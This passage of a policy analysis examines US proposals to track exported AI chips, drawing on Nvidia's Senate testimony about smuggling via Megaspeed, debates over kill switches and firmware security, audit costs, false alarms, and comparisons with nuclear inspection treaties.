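The hearings followed reports that American intelligence officials suspected Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang had admitted to an affair with her. He told senators that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had given her no sensitive information about Nvidia. No one has publicly proved the spying allegation, and China rejects it.

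Huang conceded that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, but said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any. He blamed buyers "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His explanation fits most of the known cases, but it is also a reason not to rely on a requirement that binds only Nvidia's own customers.

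Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. He also revealed that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. He said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Teter then put Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia would not sell to.

Huang had earlier said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and counted every GPU. Both statements could be true if he meant only the chips Megaspeed had installed. But then no one could tell from his count what had happened to the chips still in boxes. He told senators that data centres often keep servers boxed for weeks or months.

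Less is known about the private sessions, because the accounts come from lawmakers. They said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, and that Teter denied being in charge of it. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia had announced a new post of chief compliance officer on 30 November, the day before the sessions began. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Huang also cited Fleet Intelligence in his prepared testimony as a way to detect diversion. None of these accounts describes him explaining how it would catch an owner who tampered with the software.

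### Would tracking make chips less secure?

Opponents of tracking worry that any new way for outsiders to communicate with a chip will also give hackers a way in. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made this argument in an August 2025 post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* A back door is a hidden means of access, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. Reber compared such features to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let the US government read private communications. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government abandoned it.

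A ping-based check needs much less access than the Clipper chip did, because it reveals only the chip's rough location to the landmark server. But a mistake in the new firmware could affect millions of chips at once. A registry of every large cluster's location would also be a tempting target for spies.

The June amendment addresses some of this. Commerce would have to examine whether any stronger mechanism it considers might introduce new weaknesses. The amendment would not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity or need physical changes to the hardware. Commerce could also let a bank or hospital that distrusts the firmware accept inspectors instead.

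### The argument over kill switches

China raised fears of kill switches in 2025, before the United States required any tracking. That July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, shortly after the American government said it would allow sales of the chip to resume. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to have tracking features. It published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Soon afterwards, Chinese officials reportedly began to discourage companies from buying the H20.

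The Chinese government may have had other reasons to discourage those purchases, such as helping Huawei. But foreign buyers can't easily check Nvidia's denial. They can read the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent but not that of the chip's firmware, which is proprietary.

Huizenga's original bill gave critics some grounds for concern. It would have required Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips, which could include disabling them. If Commerce judged such a method appropriate, it would have had to require it on new exports within two years of finishing the study.

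The June amendment drops that study. It also states that it does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofence would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

Read literally, however, the amendment does not ban kill switches. It also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged, so a later administration might try to require a kill switch under a different law. Congress could reassure buyers more by banning kill switches outright, though buyers would still have to trust that Nvidia had complied.

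### Who would pay, and would customers leave?

Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave the chip measures out of the defence bill because they would harm the American AI chip industry. The industry has also opposed the Act, although Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, that the tracking was technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America.

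The cost depends mainly on the method. Even on the highest estimate, landmark servers would cost about $2 for each chip that Nvidia sells in a year. Audits cost more, especially relative to what small buyers spend. The average server in Greg Lui's purchase order was priced at $281,000. For a buyer with one such server, an audit would add about 1 per cent to that price at $3,000 a visit, or nearly 11 per cent at $30,000. For a data centre with 1,000 of them, a $30,000 visit would add about 0.01 per cent.

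Tracking might also push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers, though few could switch for now. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese companies want most of Huawei's output. Buying from AMD would not avoid the requirement either, since it would apply to comparable American chips of any brand.

That could change if Huawei's output grew or another foreign supplier appeared. Under the June amendment, Commerce would assess foreign competitors every year. It could waive the requirements only if it found that tracking unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with the foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification. These conditions would make it hard for Commerce to grant a waiver just because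 Nvidia had lost a few sales.

Supporters argue that tracking could increase sales by making the government more willing to approve exports. The original bill mentions "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries as a possible benefit. Under the June version, Commerce could recommend looser controls on countries that buy chips with security mechanisms, but it would not have to loosen them.

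### False alarms and honest buyers

Under the original bill, exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip had moved. A missed ping would seldom have met that standard, because a chip can fail to reply for many reasons, such as a broken cable. The June amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. That would catch far more smuggling, but it would also produce far more false alarms.

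Commerce would have to allow a reasonable time for someone to check or repair the mechanism first, and that period would be hard to choose. If servers often stay in their boxes for months, as Huang told senators, a one-week limit would produce many reports about honest buyers, but a six-month limit would give smugglers time to get the servers to China and sell them. Commerce could let buyers declare that their servers were in storage and send inspectors to a random sample of the warehouses.

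The burden would also differ among honest buyers. An American cloud company that controlled and repaired its own chips abroad might only have to certify regularly that it still had them. A Malaysian competitor could do the same only if Commerce decided it was reliable, and otherwise might have to undergo audits or remote checks. Nvidia similarly imposes its software requirement only on foreign neoclouds.

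American officials can investigate a company in Seattle much more easily than one in Johor, which is a practical reason to treat them differently. But the Malaysian company would reasonably see the different treatment as an advantage for its American competitors. The Commerce Department could reduce the difference by publishing the standards a foreign company must meet to certify its own chips.

### Treaties, American law and contracts

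The IAEA can inspect a nuclear plant because the plant's government has agreed to let it in. The government also has to make the operator keep accounts of its nuclear material and admit inspectors. If a state refuses, the agency's governing board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993. The report makes the refusal a dispute between governments, though it doesn't guarantee access.

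Chip tracking would have a different legal basis. Under the June amendment, Commerce could verify a chip's owner and location in any way it thought appropriate. That would authorise the checks under American law, but it would not oblige Malaysia to let American officials into a data centre. Their main leverage would be to stop the owner from getting more chips.

Nvidia's contracts have the same limitation. A neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips can agree to run the software and admit Nvidia's staff, but if it later breaks the agreement, Nvidia can do little except stop selling to it. Nvidia did this to Megaspeed when it blocked the inspections. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the Commerce Department also added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to American goods. Both measures make it harder for Megaspeed to buy more chips, but neither gives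 anyone the right to open its boxes.

A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. Nvidia could require each customer to impose the same terms on the next buyer, but a smuggler would ignore them.

Chip buyers give a kind of consent when they accept the terms of sale, but a company that needs Nvidia's chips has few alternatives, and its government may have no say. The United States can also change the rules quickly. The November 2026 rule on remote access took effect three days after BIS released it. Holland & Knight describe the rule's licence requirement for data centres as worldwide.

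Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty received benefits in return, including a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and they can leave with three months' notice. But the bargain was unequal, because the five recognised weapon states accept only limited inspections. The Chip Security Act would be similarly unequal, because its requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

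Tracking could also conflict with foreign privacy laws. Some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad, so an operator there might have to break either local law or an American condition of sale. The June amendment would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in such countries and to allow some flexibility. An on-site audit could avoid sending location data abroad every day, but auditors would still need access to the building.

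Acting alone, the United States could require tracking on new exports within a year, without waiting for dozens of governments to negotiate a treaty. But owners could refuse access to their chips unless the United States had agreements with the countries where the chips are.

The nuclear trade offers a precedent for this too. American companies generally can't export reactors or their fuel until the United States has signed a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government. A similar agreement on chips might require Malaysia to admit inspectors and make its cloud companies report the chips they hold, in return for a more dependable supply. Malaysia itself would then have agreed to the inspections, and it could make a company like Megaspeed open its boxes.
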